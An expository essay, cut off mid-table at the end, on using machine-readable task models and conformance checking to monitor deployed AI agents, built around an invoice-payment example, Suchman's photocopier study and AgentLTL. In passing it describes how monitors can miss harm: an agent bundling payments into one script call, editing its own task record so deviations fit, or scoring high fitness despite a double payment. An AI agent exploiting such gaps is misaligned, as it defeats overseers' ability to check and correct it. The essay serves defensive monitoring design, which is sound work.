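# Machine-readable task models as references for monitoring deployed AI agents

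## What a task model is and how a monitor uses one

A task model is a structured description of the goals of one kind of work, the subtasks that serve those goals, the order in which the subtasks may be done, and the conditions each must meet. Psychologists began writing such models in the 1960s to train operators of industrial plants, and software designers later used them to plan user interfaces. If the model is machine-readable, a program can compare someone's actions with it as they work. It can do the same with the actions of an AI agent.

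An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a payment service or a file system. Its trace is the recorded sequence of those actions, with their inputs and results. An overseer is the person, or the program acting for that person, who judges the actions and can stop or correct them. The overseer needs a reference to compare the actions with, which may be only a private idea of how the job normally goes. A task model seems to be a better reference because it exists at design time, before the agent starts, so it does not depend on what the agent does at run time.

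A task model differs from both a plan and a policy rule. A plan is one intended run, such as fetching invoice 4471, matching it and paying it on Friday. Paternò's *Task Models in Interactive Software Systems* makes much the same distinction between a scenario, which describes one specific sequence of activities, and a task model, which covers many activities and the time relations among them. A policy rule is a condition that every trace must meet whatever the task, for example that no payment above 5,000 euros goes out without approval. If a monitor compares an agent with a plan, it will flag two harmless steps done in the other order. The payment rule would not catch an agent that spends the afternoon reading personnel files, since no payment is involved. A task model permits many different runs and still gives the overseer something to check at each step, but somebody has to write it.

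### Goals, subtasks and when to stop dividing them

The classic way to write a task model is hierarchical task analysis, which John Annett and K. D. Duncan published in 1967 and which, according to Stanton (2006) in *Hierarchical task analysis*, had been in continuous use for more than 30 years. The older method, time-and-motion study, listed an operator's movements, which told a trainer little about people whose job was mostly to watch a steel or petrochemical process and make decisions about it. In hierarchical task analysis, the analyst starts with goals and comes to actions later, because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes depending on the circumstances, as Annett (2003) explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*.

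A goal here is a state of affairs that somebody could check. The analyst defines an operation for each goal, with an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback (the sign that the goal has been achieved). For an agent that pays supplier invoices, the input for the step "pay" is an invoice that matches a purchase order, the action is a call to the payment service, and the feedback is the bank's confirmation. Annett complains that analysts neglect feedback, partly because they write "do x" where they should write "achieve state x". The difference matters because an agent can call the payment service, receive an error message and continue as if the supplier had been paid.

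The analyst then divides each goal into subgoals, and those into further subgoals, a process known as decomposition. The subtasks under a node should not overlap, and together they should make up the whole of it. For the invoice agent the result might look like this:

```
0  Pay a supplier invoice
│     order: 1, 2, then 3 if the total is above 5,000, then 4, 5
├── 1  Fetch the invoice
├── 2  Match it to the purchase order
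│   │     order: 2.1, 2.2
│   ├── 2.1  Open the purchase order
│   └── 2.2  Compare supplier, amount and bank account
├── 3  Get approval from the budget holder
├── 4  Pay
└── 5  File the record
```

The numbers only label the nodes. The line beneath a node with subtasks sets their order. Annett calls this line a "plan", but "ordering rule" is clearer because the line gives a rule for ordering subtasks, not the intended course of a single run. The rule can be a fixed sequence, a decision (if the total is above the limit, get approval), or a requirement to do two things at once, as when a warship's crew must scan for new threats while classifying those it has already found.

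An analyst could keep dividing tasks indefinitely. "Open the purchase order", for example, includes logging in, typing a number and reading a page. Annett and Duncan's stopping rule is to stop dividing a node once the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, *p* × *c*, is acceptably low. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the agent fetches the wrong invoice once in 100 runs and each mistake wastes one euro's worth of time. The expected loss is one cent per run, so node 1 needs no further detail. Suppose also that the agent overlooks a changed bank account once in 2,000 runs and each mistake sends 8,000 euros to a fraudster. The expected loss is four euros per run, so the analyst divides node 2 and makes comparing the bank accounts a separate subtask.

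The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to obtain, and Annett concedes that analysts often have to estimate both numbers. He also points out that performance depends on the operator as well as the system, so a training course for novices needs a much finer analysis than a change of equipment for experienced staff. By the same reasoning, a tree that is detailed enough for one agent may be too coarse for its successor or for a cheaper language model that replaces it. Monitoring adds a constraint that trainers did not have, because a monitor can only check steps that appear in the trace. If the agent compares two bank accounts internally, with no tool call, the trace has no record of the comparison, so node 2.2 is useful only if the comparison runs as a separate, logged step.

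Annett's chapter offers little evidence about the quality of the trees people write, and what it offers is not encouraging. One survey of practice found that only half the studies had stated a stopping rule. In an experiment, students with some training analysed either painting a door or making a cup of tea. They did poorly, especially at building an adequate hierarchy, and better training helped but did not eliminate the problem. Annett adds that analysts rarely, if ever, report testing whether their recommendations worked. These weaknesses are less serious in training, where a skilled instructor will notice a bad syllabus, than in monitoring, where a program applies the tree to every run and people act on the result.

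These trees have been used to judge performance before. Annett and colleagues analysed the work of an anti-submarine team in a warship's operations room, wrote down how an observer could tell that the team had attained each goal, and used those criteria to build a scoring system for instructors. The instructors were still present, though, and used the scores to supplement their own comments.

### Order that a program can follow

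Annett's ordering rules are mostly ordinary sentences, which suits human readers. Paternò calls the method's treatment of relations between activities "rather rudimentary", and his own notation, ConcurTaskTrees, puts operators with fixed meanings between the tasks of a tree. He describes a cash machine. The customer first gains access, in three steps that must come in sequence, and can then choose among withdrawing cash, depositing cash and getting information, as many times as they like. The operators that matter most for the invoice agent are these:

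| Operator | What it permits | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence ("enabling") | A task may start once the one before it has finished | Match after fetching |
| Choice | One of several tasks; starting one rules out the others | Pay by transfer or by card |
| Concurrency | Tasks may overlap or alternate | Check the amount and the bank account in any mixture |
| Iteration | The task may start again after it finishes | Work through a pile of invoices |
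| Optional | The run may leave the task out | Approval for small sums |

ConcurTaskTrees also has an operator that lets one task stop another, which could represent an overseer's stop button, and an operator for suspending a task and resuming it later.

Once the operators are fixed, a program can work out which tasks may come next at any moment. Paternò's editing tool includes a simulator that lists the enabled tasks, lets the designer pick one, and then lists the tasks that choice enables. If the simulator took an agent's tool calls instead of the designer's clicks, it would do much of what a monitor does.

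The rules behind such a list need to be exact, but for a long time they were partly informal. HAMSTERS, a related notation from the French computing laboratory IRIT, has its own simulator. *Task Model Design and Analysis with Alloy*, by Cunha, Macedo and Kang, formalizes how a HAMSTERS model behaves. They found no formal description in the literature, so they worked mainly from their experience with the simulators. Their version tracks which tasks are enabled, running, finished or done. A task can be enabled only if its parent is enabled. An elementary task is no longer enabled once it is done, and under a choice, a task is no longer enabled once one of its siblings is running. An iterative task can finish without being done, so it can start again. Each elementary task also has a guard, a condition on the state of the system that must hold before the task becomes available.

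Writing this in logic let the researchers test models before use. They used an automatic analyser to check models with up to six tasks and at most three subtasks per node, and verified that, within runs of ten transitions, none could get stuck before reaching its main goal. They also found flaws in the interaction design and written requirements of a planning tool for air traffic controllers. A company could test its invoice model in the same way at design time to find errors such as an approval step that can never begin. These tests would not show whether the company's clerks do the job differently from the model.

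For storage and exchange, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a format based on ConcurTaskTrees in April 2014. Paternò, Santoro and colleagues (2014), in *MBUI*, define an XML schema, that is, a set of rules for what a valid file must contain. Operators are tags that enclose the tasks they govern, and any task can have a precondition and a postcondition built from comparisons and logical connectives. In that format the invoice tree looks roughly like this:

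```xml
<TaskModel taskModelID="supplier-invoice">
 <Abstract Identifier="0" Name="Pay a supplier invoice"><Enabling>
  <System Identifier="1" Name="Fetch the invoice"/>
  <System Identifier="2" Name="Match to purchase order"><Enabling>
   <System Identifier="2.1" Name="Open the purchase order"/>
   <System Identifier="2.2" Name="Compare the details"/>
  </Enabling></System>
  <Interaction Identifier="3" Name="Get approval">
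   <Optional value="true"/><Iterative value="false"/>
  </Interaction>
  <System Identifier="4" Name="Pay">
   <Precondition operator="or">
    <ConditionGroup operator="lteq">
     <DomainObjectLiteral domain_object="invoice.total"/>
     <ValueLiteral value="5000"/>
    </ConditionGroup>
    <ConditionGroup operator="eq">
     <DomainObjectLiteral domain_object="approval"/>
     <ValueLiteral value="granted"/>
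    </ConditionGroup>
   </Precondition>
  </System>
  <System Identifier="5" Name="File the record"/>
 </Enabling></Abstract>
</TaskModel>
```

Approval is optional here, but the precondition on node 4 requires that either the total is at most 5,000 or somebody has granted approval. Without this precondition, the agent could skip approval for an invoice of any size. The limit is the same as in the policy rule above, but here it is attached to the one step where it applies.

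The W3C format is an example of what is possible, not a required standard. Its working group stopped pursuing a formal W3C recommendation and published it as a note, without endorsement from the consortium's members. Paternò and colleagues wrote it for user-interface design tools, so it sorts tasks into those done by the user, by the system, or by both together. An agent fits only loosely under "system". Their comparison of 18 task-modelling languages also shows how little the field had agreed on. All 18 can express sequence, but only ConcurTaskTrees has all six of the operators they compare, and three have only sequence.

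### From an action to a verdict

Suppose now that a monitor holds this model and sees every tool call before the tool carries it out. Between calls it remembers which nodes are done and which are enabled. For each new call it goes through the same routine:

1. It observes the action, with its inputs, and takes from the results of earlier actions whatever it will need (the invoice total, the budget holder's answer).
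2. It maps the action to a node. The tree has "Open the purchase order" in it and the trace has a request to a database with an order number, so somebody has to write down beforehand which calls count as which task.
3. It checks the order, by looking for the node among those the ordering rules now allow, and then the node's conditions.
4. It returns a verdict and, if the action went ahead, updates the lists.

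The verdict is "fits" if the action has a node and passes both checks, "deviates" if it has a node and fails one of them, and "not covered" if it has no node. Here is a run in which the agent handles an invoice for 8,400 euros on which the supplier forgot to print the order number:

| Action in the trace | Node | Nodes the order allows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the invoice | 1 | 1 | Fits |
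| E-mails the supplier to ask for the order number | none | 2.1 | Not covered |
| Opens the purchase order | 2.1 | 2.1 | Fits |
| Compares the details, which all agree | 2.2 | 2.2 | Fits |
| Tries to pay 8,400 euros | 4 | 3, 4 | Deviates: above the limit, no approval |

The payment passes the order check, because approval is an optional task, but fails the precondition. If the agent had obtained approval, paid, and then tried to pay again, the second payment would have failed the order check, because node 4 would already be done and is not iterative. Cunha and colleagues model operator errors of this sort as omission, duplication and wrong order. An agent that never files the record makes no wrong call, so a monitor that checks one call at a time can only report the omission when the run ends or a deadline passes. Adding up the verdicts over a whole trace gives some measure of its conformance,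 the degree to which it fits the model, but there is more than one way to add them up.

The mapping is the weak step in this routine. The tree has one node for paying, but an agent with command-line access can write a short script that pays three suppliers and deletes a file, and the trace may then show only one action, "run script". Whether the monitor detects the payments depends on how closely it inspects the call. A run can also be harmful even when the monitor's verdict is "fits". If a fraudster has planted a false purchase order to match a false invoice, the agent can perform every step in the right order, meet every condition, and still pay the fraudster.

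Comparing logs with task models predates agent monitoring. Paternò describes evaluators who recorded people using a program and compared the logs with a model of the tasks it supported to find usability problems. There, a mismatch is treated as a fault in the software, whose designers had failed to make the task easy, whereas in agent monitoring it is treated as a fault in the agent. This is fair to the agent only if the model correctly describes what it should have done.

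### Why "not covered" needs a verdict of its own

A monitor that returned only "fits" and "deviates" would have to put every action without a node in the task model under one or the other. If it counted them all as deviations, the agent would set off an alarm whenever it asked a sensible question, as in the e-mail to the supplier, and the overseer would soon have a long list of false alarms. If it let them all pass, it would also let through an agent that opens the payroll folder, which has no node in the invoice tree either. The task model provides no basis for distinguishing the two actions. With a separate verdict for such actions, the overseer at least knows that the model doesn't cover them and that the judgement has to come from somewhere else.

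Human procedures have long provided for this. The best-known example in Annett's chapter is an analysis of a supermarket checkout, which has five top-level tasks. The fifth is "Refer to supervisor", for problems the cashier cannot deal with. According to a note in the same analysis, supervisors are not always at their desks.

A model's coverage is the share of acceptable behaviour, and the share of relevant risks, that a monitor can judge using the model. The lower the coverage, the more often the result is "not covered". The two shares can differ widely. The invoice model covers nearly everything a well-behaved agent does on an ordinary day, and the risk of an unapproved payment, but it contains nothing about confidential files. An analyst can raise coverage by asking what might happen as well as what should. Annett recommends this, and warns that watching people at work reveals little about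 uncommon events, which may be the critical ones.

This may be good enough for paying invoices, where surprises are few and most of them will have nodes after some months. In an open-ended task, nobody can list the steps, and sometimes the goal, before the work begins. An example is "find out why our supplier costs went up and do something about it". The analyst can write a top level for that task (collect figures, look for causes, propose changes) but very little underneath, because what the agent should do on the second day depends on what it found on the first. Nearly every action then has either no node or one so broad that anything fits it. The broad node is arguably worse, because the monitor keeps returning "fits" and nobody learns that it has stopped checking anything. A reference is also most useful to overseers in open-ended work, because they have no routine of their own to fall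 back on.

### What present monitoring lacks

People who run AI systems today mostly report problems more basic than this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published in March 2026 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said that monitoring methods lack trusted standards, that it is often unclear what to monitor, and that it is unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Logs are scattered across distributed systems, and unanticipated agent activity is hard to see. Without high-quality examples of correct output, there is often "no reliable reference" for deciding whether a language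 model's answer is right. An agent may also produce different results when given the same task twice, so a recording of one good run is a poor standard for judging the next.

This is a record, taken from notes, of what practitioners say they lack, not a measurement of how often monitoring fails. Rao and colleagues do not propose task models as a remedy. A task model would address some of the complaints, since it is a baseline that tolerates variation between runs, and its conditions are thresholds. It would not fix the scattered logs, which the monitor needs before it can compare anything. It would also face another barrier that Rao and colleagues list, which is that monitoring depends heavily on the use case. A firm that uses agents for forty kinds of work would need forty models and would have to keep them all up to date.

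It remains an open question whether overseers can use a task model written at design time, or when the agent receives its task, as the standard for judging the agent's actions while it runs. Eight cases bear on this question, from a study of photocopier users in the 1980s to agent systems and an incident in July 2026. In each, the relevant points are how people divided up the task, how they compared actions with the model, what they measured, and where the model stopped being usable as a reference.

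## Suchman's photocopier study and the argument that plans cannot cover open work

A well-known objection to judging people's actions by a plan comes from a study of people making photocopies. In the early 1980s, Xerox's field staff passed on complaints that one of its copiers was "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, because even a complex copier is a fairly simple machine. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's Palo Alto research centre, watched newcomers use it in real offices for about 20 hours, but she was as confused as they were and decided she needed video. She then filmed people using the same copier for the first time, now with an "expert help system" that gave them instructions as they went. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis that became a book in 1987, describes these sessions.

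Photocopying is close to an ideal case for a task model. Suchman lists reasons a designer might expect to predict how people do it: they have a practical purpose, the machine's functions limit what that purpose can be, the machine partly enforces the order of the steps, and the designer can specify what counts as doing each step properly. So open-ended work does not explain why the plan failed as a reference in her study.

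### How the help system followed its users

A user began by answering questions on a screen, such as whether the original was bound and how many copies to make. From the answers the program selected a plan for the job and displayed its instructions one screen at a time. It then treated the plan as the user's own, on the assumption that somebody who follows the instructions is carrying out the plan behind them. Sensors registered certain changes in the copier, such as a closed cover or a pressed button, and the program used these to find the user's place in the plan. For a bound document, the first part of the plan looked roughly like this:

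```
1  Set the control panel
2  Open the lid (the "Bound Document Aid")
3  Place the original on the glass; close the inner cover
4  Get the machine ready
5  Press Start       requires: panel set, lid open,
                               inner cover closed, machine ready
6  Print             requires: Start pressed
```

The program worked backwards, checking whether step 6 was complete and, if not, going back to whichever earlier step would meet the missing requirement. This made it more flexible than a fixed list of steps. When one pair of users restarted a job to shrink the image, with their document still on the glass, the program skipped the instructions they had already followed and told them to press Start. It had no sensor for paper on the glass and relied on the inner cover being closed.

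Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns. The first recorded what users did that the machine could not detect, such as reading aloud, pointing and arguing. The second recorded the few actions its sensors registered, the third what users could see of the machine's response, and the fourth the designers' reason for that response. The user and the machine shared only the middle two columns, so by comparing the outer two she could find the moment when the user's understanding of the job diverged from the program's plan. She encouraged but did not require people to work in pairs, because two people who share a task have to tell each other what they think is going on. Much of what she knew about their intentions came from this talk, which the program never received.

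### A false alarm and a garden path

One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The automatic feeder took only loose sheets, so they first had to copy each page once on the glass to make a loose master, then run the master through the feeder. An early screen explained this. After the first page they found one sheet in the output tray. They had done everything correctly, but because they had asked for five copies, they decided that something had gone wrong. The screen showed the next instruction, which made sense only if nothing had gone wrong, and the machine offered no explanation because no sensor could detect their worry. Later they guessed that the other four copies would appear by themselves, waited eleven seconds, and then wondered whether they had to do the whole procedure five times.

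Suchman calls this a false alarm. The machine's plan was right, but the users compared a correct action with their own reference, which contained the final result and none of the intermediate stages. An overseer of an agent could easily do the same. If she thinks of "pay the invoice" as a single act, she may stop an agent that has put the invoice on hold, although a hold is a normal stage in many accounts departments. Showing her the task model might help, but an overview on a screen did not help Xerox's users.

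The opposite failure is what Suchman calls a garden path, where an error passes because the action fits the plan. Another pair wanted four copies of a document of three loose pages. Older copiers took one page at a time, while this one needed the whole document in the feeder at once. The instruction was explicit, but there is no sign that they read it. In Suchman's columns, slightly simplified, the episode went like this:

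| Not available to the machine | Available to the machine | Available to the users | Designers' rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They mean to copy page by page | A page goes into the feeder | Instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| They take it that the machine will copy page one | Start pressed | Four copies, and a message that the copies are made | The job is complete |
| They think page two is next | Page one comes out, page two goes in | Instruction to remove the original | An original is still in the feeder |

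At this point the users were stuck. They thought they had done their part and were waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program would not continue until the feeder was empty.

The subtask was "load all the pages", but the program's condition was only that something was in the feeder, which many incorrect ways of loading also meet. Suchman grants that a test for more than one page is easy to imagine, but it would fail when someone copies a single page. A proper test would have to use the length of the particular document, which an observer could learn from the users' talk. Node 2.1 of the invoice tree, "Open the purchase order", has the same weakness if its condition is only that some purchase order is open.

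People also took the new instruction as a sign that they had done everything on the previous screen properly, including steps that the program had no sensor to check. An overseer who sees "fits" beside a payment may likewise assume that the agent compared the bank accounts carefully.

Several pairs closed the whole lid when they should have closed the inner cover. This undid their previous step, so the program displayed the instruction for that step again. Some took it for the next instruction and concluded that they had closed the right thing. The program had in effect detected a deviation, but it could only report one by displaying another screen of instructions, which was also how it responded to a correct action.

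Suchman wanted to describe what happened and deliberately avoided a coding scheme fixed in advance. She didn't count errors, so the study is good evidence of how a reference can fail but doesn't show how often that happens. It also concerns one machine with few sensors. Her conclusions about planned action in general rest more on argument than on the tapes.

### Plans as something people consult

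Suchman begins with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two navigators. The European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off for an island and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman calls this situated action. She argues that all purposeful action, including the European's, is essentially situated because its course depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

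Suchman mainly argues that a description of an action is always incomplete, however much detail it includes. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel once asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, until the students told him it was impossible. Instructions have the same gaps, which whoever follows them has to fill on the spot. Suchman therefore considers the vagueness of plans useful, because it leaves room for circumstances. People consult a plan when they get stuck and cite it afterwards to explain themselves, so it is a resource for their action but does not determine it.

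A shopping example that Suchman borrows from the philosopher John Searle shows how her argument relates to monitoring. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective writes down everything he takes. The shopper's list specifies how the shopping should turn out, but not how to do it, such as which aisle to visit first or which brand to choose. If the two lists differ, either the shopper or the detective may have made the mistake. Suchman says one needs independent access to the shopper's list and a record of the activity to find out which. An overseer with a task model written at design time and a complete trace of the agent's actions has something close to both.

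The wife can also use the list to discover that her husband bought pork chops when he should have bought bacon. So a reference can be good enough to judge an action without determining the action or explaining how it came about. Suchman's argument is a serious problem for the narrower practice of treating every departure from the listed steps as a fault and every matching step as proof that the person is following the plan. The help system relied on the second inference.

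She also warns that when people later write about an action in terms of the instructions, they leave out whatever the instructions don't mention. A conformance report that listed only the nodes of the invoice tree would likewise leave out the agent's visit to the payroll folder.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, objected to the group of views known as situated action. In *Situated Action* (1993), they reject the claims that symbolic models cannot account for how people deal with a changing world and that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. They argue that the programs their opponents offered as alternatives were also symbolic.

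I think Vera and Simon are right that a formal model can allow for changing circumstances, and the copier gives them some support. Its help system was a symbolic program, and it handled a restarted job because it checked the state of the machine at every step. With a page count and a memory of earlier runs, it could have avoided some of the other problems.

 Somebody still has to think of the circumstances beforehand and give the program a way to detect them.

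Suchman (1993) answered Vera and Simon in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Her position was narrower than the one they attacked, since her thesis never claims that planning is irrelevant. In a later account, in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she says that people certainly make plans and find them useful, but that a plan is "something you refer to along the way" and have to apply to the circumstances you meet. She adds that the help system could not follow people just by assuming they were carrying out a plan, because it had too little access to what they were doing.

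Much of the exchange concerned whether minds work with symbols, a dispute that *Situated cognition*, a later paper, traces to old puzzles in philosophy and psychology. Monitoring does not require settling that dispute. Another participant, Clancey (1993), makes a more useful point for monitoring in *Situated action*, that the representations in such models are stored descriptions created by a human interpreter. If a task model is somebody's description of the work, then "deviates" means that the agent and the model's author disagree, and the author may be wrong.

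### Steps or limits when a supplier merges

In *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999), the human-factors engineer Kim Vicente argued that step-by-step models are brittle in systems open to unforeseen events, because the steps are right only for the situations the analyst had in mind. He proposed that analysts instead model the limits on action, meaning what the work must achieve and what the system and its surroundings allow, and let workers decide how to act within them. Vicente compares step-by-step models to street directions and models of limits to a map, which takes more effort to use than directions but still works when a road is closed.

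Suppose a supplier called Hartmann has merged into a larger firm, Velio. An invoice arrives from Velio with a new bank account, while the purchase order still names Hartmann and the old account. The invoice tree has a step for comparing these details but none for handling legitimate differences.

A model of limits for the same work might state that money goes only to the firm that is owed it or to its legal successor, and only to an account that the supplier has confirmed through a contact already on file. It might add that payments against an order never exceed the value of the goods received. The two models then give these verdicts:

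| What the agent does | Step-by-step model | Model of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the merger in the company register | Not covered | Within limits |
| Asks the contact on file to confirm the new account | Not covered | Within limits |
| Pays Velio after the contact confirms | Deviates: details differ from the order | Within limits |
| Pays Velio at once, relying on the invoice alone | Deviates: details differ from the order | Breaks a limit: account unconfirmed |
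| Reads about the merger for two days and never pays | Not covered, then a missing payment at the deadline | Within limits |

The careful payment and the reckless one get the same result under the step-by-step model. This matters because a fraudster who pretends that a supplier has merged will send much the same invoice as a supplier that really has. The model of limits separates the two payments because it requires the confirmation. But it does not flag the agent that reads for two days, since no limit forbids wasting time. The step-by-step model at least shows that the payment is missing.

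An analyst could add a branch for mergers to the tree, but the tree would need another branch if a supplier went bankrupt and its administrator asked for the money. The limit about who is owed the money already covers that case, provided that the monitor can find out who the administrator is. The main drawback of Vicente's approach for monitoring is that checking who is legally owed a payment requires reliable facts from outside the trace, or a person to supply them, whereas a program can check the order of tool calls from the trace alone. Like policy rules, limits also cover only what somebody thought to forbid.

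The two kinds of model can be combined. The W3C format already attaches conditions to steps, so an analyst could keep a loose order at the top of the tree and put most of the detail into the conditions.

### From copier users to agents with a full log

Wang and Lu take a view close to Suchman's in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, which discusses people who work with AI agents. They say that professional work such as software engineering, research and design "rarely" follows predefined steps, because goals shift and people discover what the problem is by working on it. They treat this as a premise of their conceptual framework and did not measure it. They propose keeping an explicit record of the work, called a process, that both the person and the agent can change as they go. The record holds the current understanding of the problem, the workflow, the available operations, the working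 materials, and reflections on what should change. A change to the record may redefine the goal, rearrange the steps, or only move attention to another part of the work.

Agents are easier to monitor than Suchman's users in one respect. Her copier registered only a handful of physical changes, whereas a monitor can log every tool call an agent makes. Much of her first column, which held the actions the machine could not detect, would move to the second. If an agent had to send a three-page document to a printer and sent only one page, the log would show the document's length and the number of pages sent, and a condition comparing the two would catch the error. Garden paths caused by poor sensors should therefore become rarer, as long as somebody writes the condition.

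Other garden paths would remain. For example, the log can record an approval without showing that the budget holder read the invoice. Many agents also write out their reasoning, which resembles the talk that Suchman recorded between her users. But her users talked because they needed to understand each other, while an agent's written reasoning may leave out what led to the action.

A fuller log helps even less with false alarms, because they come from the overseer's mistaken expectations. It may make them more common, since an overseer who sees every intermediate step has more chances to be surprised.

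Logging also doesn't help when the statement of the task goes out of date. One of Suchman's pairs had told the machine that their document was bound, which was true when they started. They then made a loose master copy, found the pages of their final copies in the wrong order, and tried again from the master. The program displayed instructions to copy the bound document again. They opened and closed the lid, hoping the program would count the step as done, and Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had also moved the inner cover. They eventually went back to the first screen and changed their answer to say the document was not bound.

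That correction was honest, and Wang and Lu want to make such changes easy. But they also create a risk for an overseer, because an agent that can edit the record of its own task can make a deviation fit by changing the record, just as the pair got past the unwanted instructions by changing their answer. For the record to remain a reference, the overseer has to approve changes to the goal and the limits before they take effect, and keep the earlier version for comparison. The agent could still be free to rearrange its steps or turn to another part of the work, since Suchman and Vicente would expect any competent worker to make those changes.

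## Checking recorded agent runs against a process model (AgentLTL)

If the overseer keeps a fixed version of the task model and a full log of the agent's actions, a program can compare the two after the run. Methods for this already exist because companies' order and payment systems record what staff do with each case. Process mining studies such records, and conformance checking is the branch of process mining that compares them with the process the company intended.

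According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025), a program needs an event log and a process model for this. The log holds a trace for each case, such as a single invoice. The model sets out the orders in which the activities may occur. The model is often a flow diagram in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), which has steps and branches like the invoice tree but no goals above them.

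Take an invoice above the approval limit. The model is fetch, match, approve, pay, file. The agent's trace is fetch, approve, pay, pay, file, so it never compared the invoice with the purchase order, and it paid twice. Rehse and colleagues sort the techniques that could find this into three families:

- Rule-based techniques derive separate rules from the model and test each one. Here "match must follow fetch" and "pay at most once" both fail.
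- Token replay moves markers, called tokens, through the diagram. Each step uses up the token left by the step before it and leaves one for the next. "Approve" finds no token from the match, and the second "pay" finds none from an approval, so the program has to add two. Two more are left over at the end.
- Alignment looks for the permitted run that is closest to the trace and lists the differences. Rehse and colleagues call it the current state of the art.

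### An alignment by hand

For this invoice the alignment looks like this, with a dash wherever one side has no counterpart:

| Agent's trace | fetch | – | approve | pay | pay | file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest permitted run | fetch | match | approve | pay | – | file |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The costs follow the default in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020), where a matching pair costs nothing and each unmatched step costs 1. The total is 2. In the worst case nothing matches, so all five steps of the trace and all five steps of the model are unmatched, which costs 10. Fitness is 1 minus the actual cost divided by the worst cost:

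1 − 2/10 = 0.8

The alignment could equally have matched the second payment and treated the first as the extra one. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) points out that a trace can have several optimal alignments and that one of them is often enough. The choice doesn't affect the score, but it matters to an investigator if the two payments went to different accounts.

A fitness of 0.8 sounds like a decent run with a couple of slips, but this agent sent 8,400 euros to a supplier twice. The same arithmetic for some other runs shows how little the number has to do with harm:

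| What the agent does | Cost | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the match and pays twice | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Skips the match and files the record twice | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Skips the approval | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Forgets to file the record | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Does every step but pays twice | 1 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Does every step and also e-mails the supplier a question | 1 | 11 | 0.91 |

Averaging makes this worse. If 99 flawless runs stand beside the one that scored 0.8, the fitness of the whole log is 0.998.

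An analyst can change the costs, for example by setting the cost of an unmatched payment to 20 and leaving everything else at 1. The run that skips the match and pays twice then costs 21 out of a possible 67, for a fitness of 0.69, while the run with the extra e-mail scores 0.98. That ranking is better, but choosing the 20 requires the same guess about the cost of failure as Annett and Duncan's stopping rule. An overseer is probably better off reading the list of differences than the score. Deviations are not always faults, and *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) notes that they can reveal good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process.

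Rehse and colleagues write that few organisations use conformance checking. They attribute this partly to the computing effort it takes, its focus on the order of steps over data and people, and its need for a process model, which many organisations do not have.

### Rules about order in time

A flow diagram lists what may happen, and everything else counts as a deviation. A model can instead list only constraints. Klessascheck and Pufahl (2025), in *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring*, call the first kind of model imperative and the second declarative.

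Declarative rules are often formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step", and W for "until, or for ever", where the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. Three rules for a single invoice might be:

```
1   G (fetch → F file)       an invoice once fetched is eventually filed
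2   (¬ pay) W match          no payment before the match
3   G (pay → ¬ X F pay)      after a payment, no further payment
```

On the trace above, rule 1 holds, rule 2 fails at the first payment, and rule 3 fails at the second. The overseer learns which rules failed and where, and can treat a double payment as an emergency without first deciding how many missing filings would be equally serious.

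The rules can also depend on data and time. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli et al., 2026) gives a hospital example in which surgery must follow a patient's assessment within 36 hours if the patient's temperature is at most 37 degrees. An approval rule that applies only above 5,000 euros has the same form. The paper's planner also gives each rule its own penalty for violation.

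A declarative model permits any behaviour it does not explicitly forbid, as Wittlinger and colleagues say. The e-mail to the supplier therefore passes, which is an improvement on the alignment, but opening the payroll folder also passes. Neither method has a separate verdict for behaviour the model does not cover.

A monitor can check some of these rules while the agent is running and others only afterwards. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use three verdicts for this: satisfied, violated, and neither yet. After every event, their method rewrites each rule as what must still hold for the rest of the run. After the first payment, the rewritten rule 3 includes "no payment from now on", and a second payment turns the rule into "false". Rule 1 stays at "the record must still be filed" until the agent files it or the run ends. The rewritten rules are readable,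 so a monitor can also put them in the agent's instructions as reminders.

Klessascheck and Pufahl reviewed studies that monitor compliance with laws and guidelines and found that people do various steps by hand. They also report an objection to using conformance checking for this purpose, which is that the reference model itself must be shown to comply with the regulation. If a company's model leaves out a legally required check, a run that skips the check can still have perfect fitness.

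### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) applies temporal rules to agents that call tools. Its framework stores each call as an event with the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the trace, so a rule can refer to values as well as names. If an agent processes several invoices, rule 3 above would wrongly flag the payment of the second one. AgentLTL can avoid this by collecting the values that occur in a trace, such as the invoice numbers, and testing a rule separately for each. Rule writers can add their own functions where the built-in vocabulary is too limited.

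A specification is a list of constraints with weights. The compliance score is 1 minus the weight of the broken constraints divided by the weight of all of them. Elkoussy and Perez arrange the constraints in six layers and give each layer a weight:

| What the constraint checks | Weight |
|---|---|
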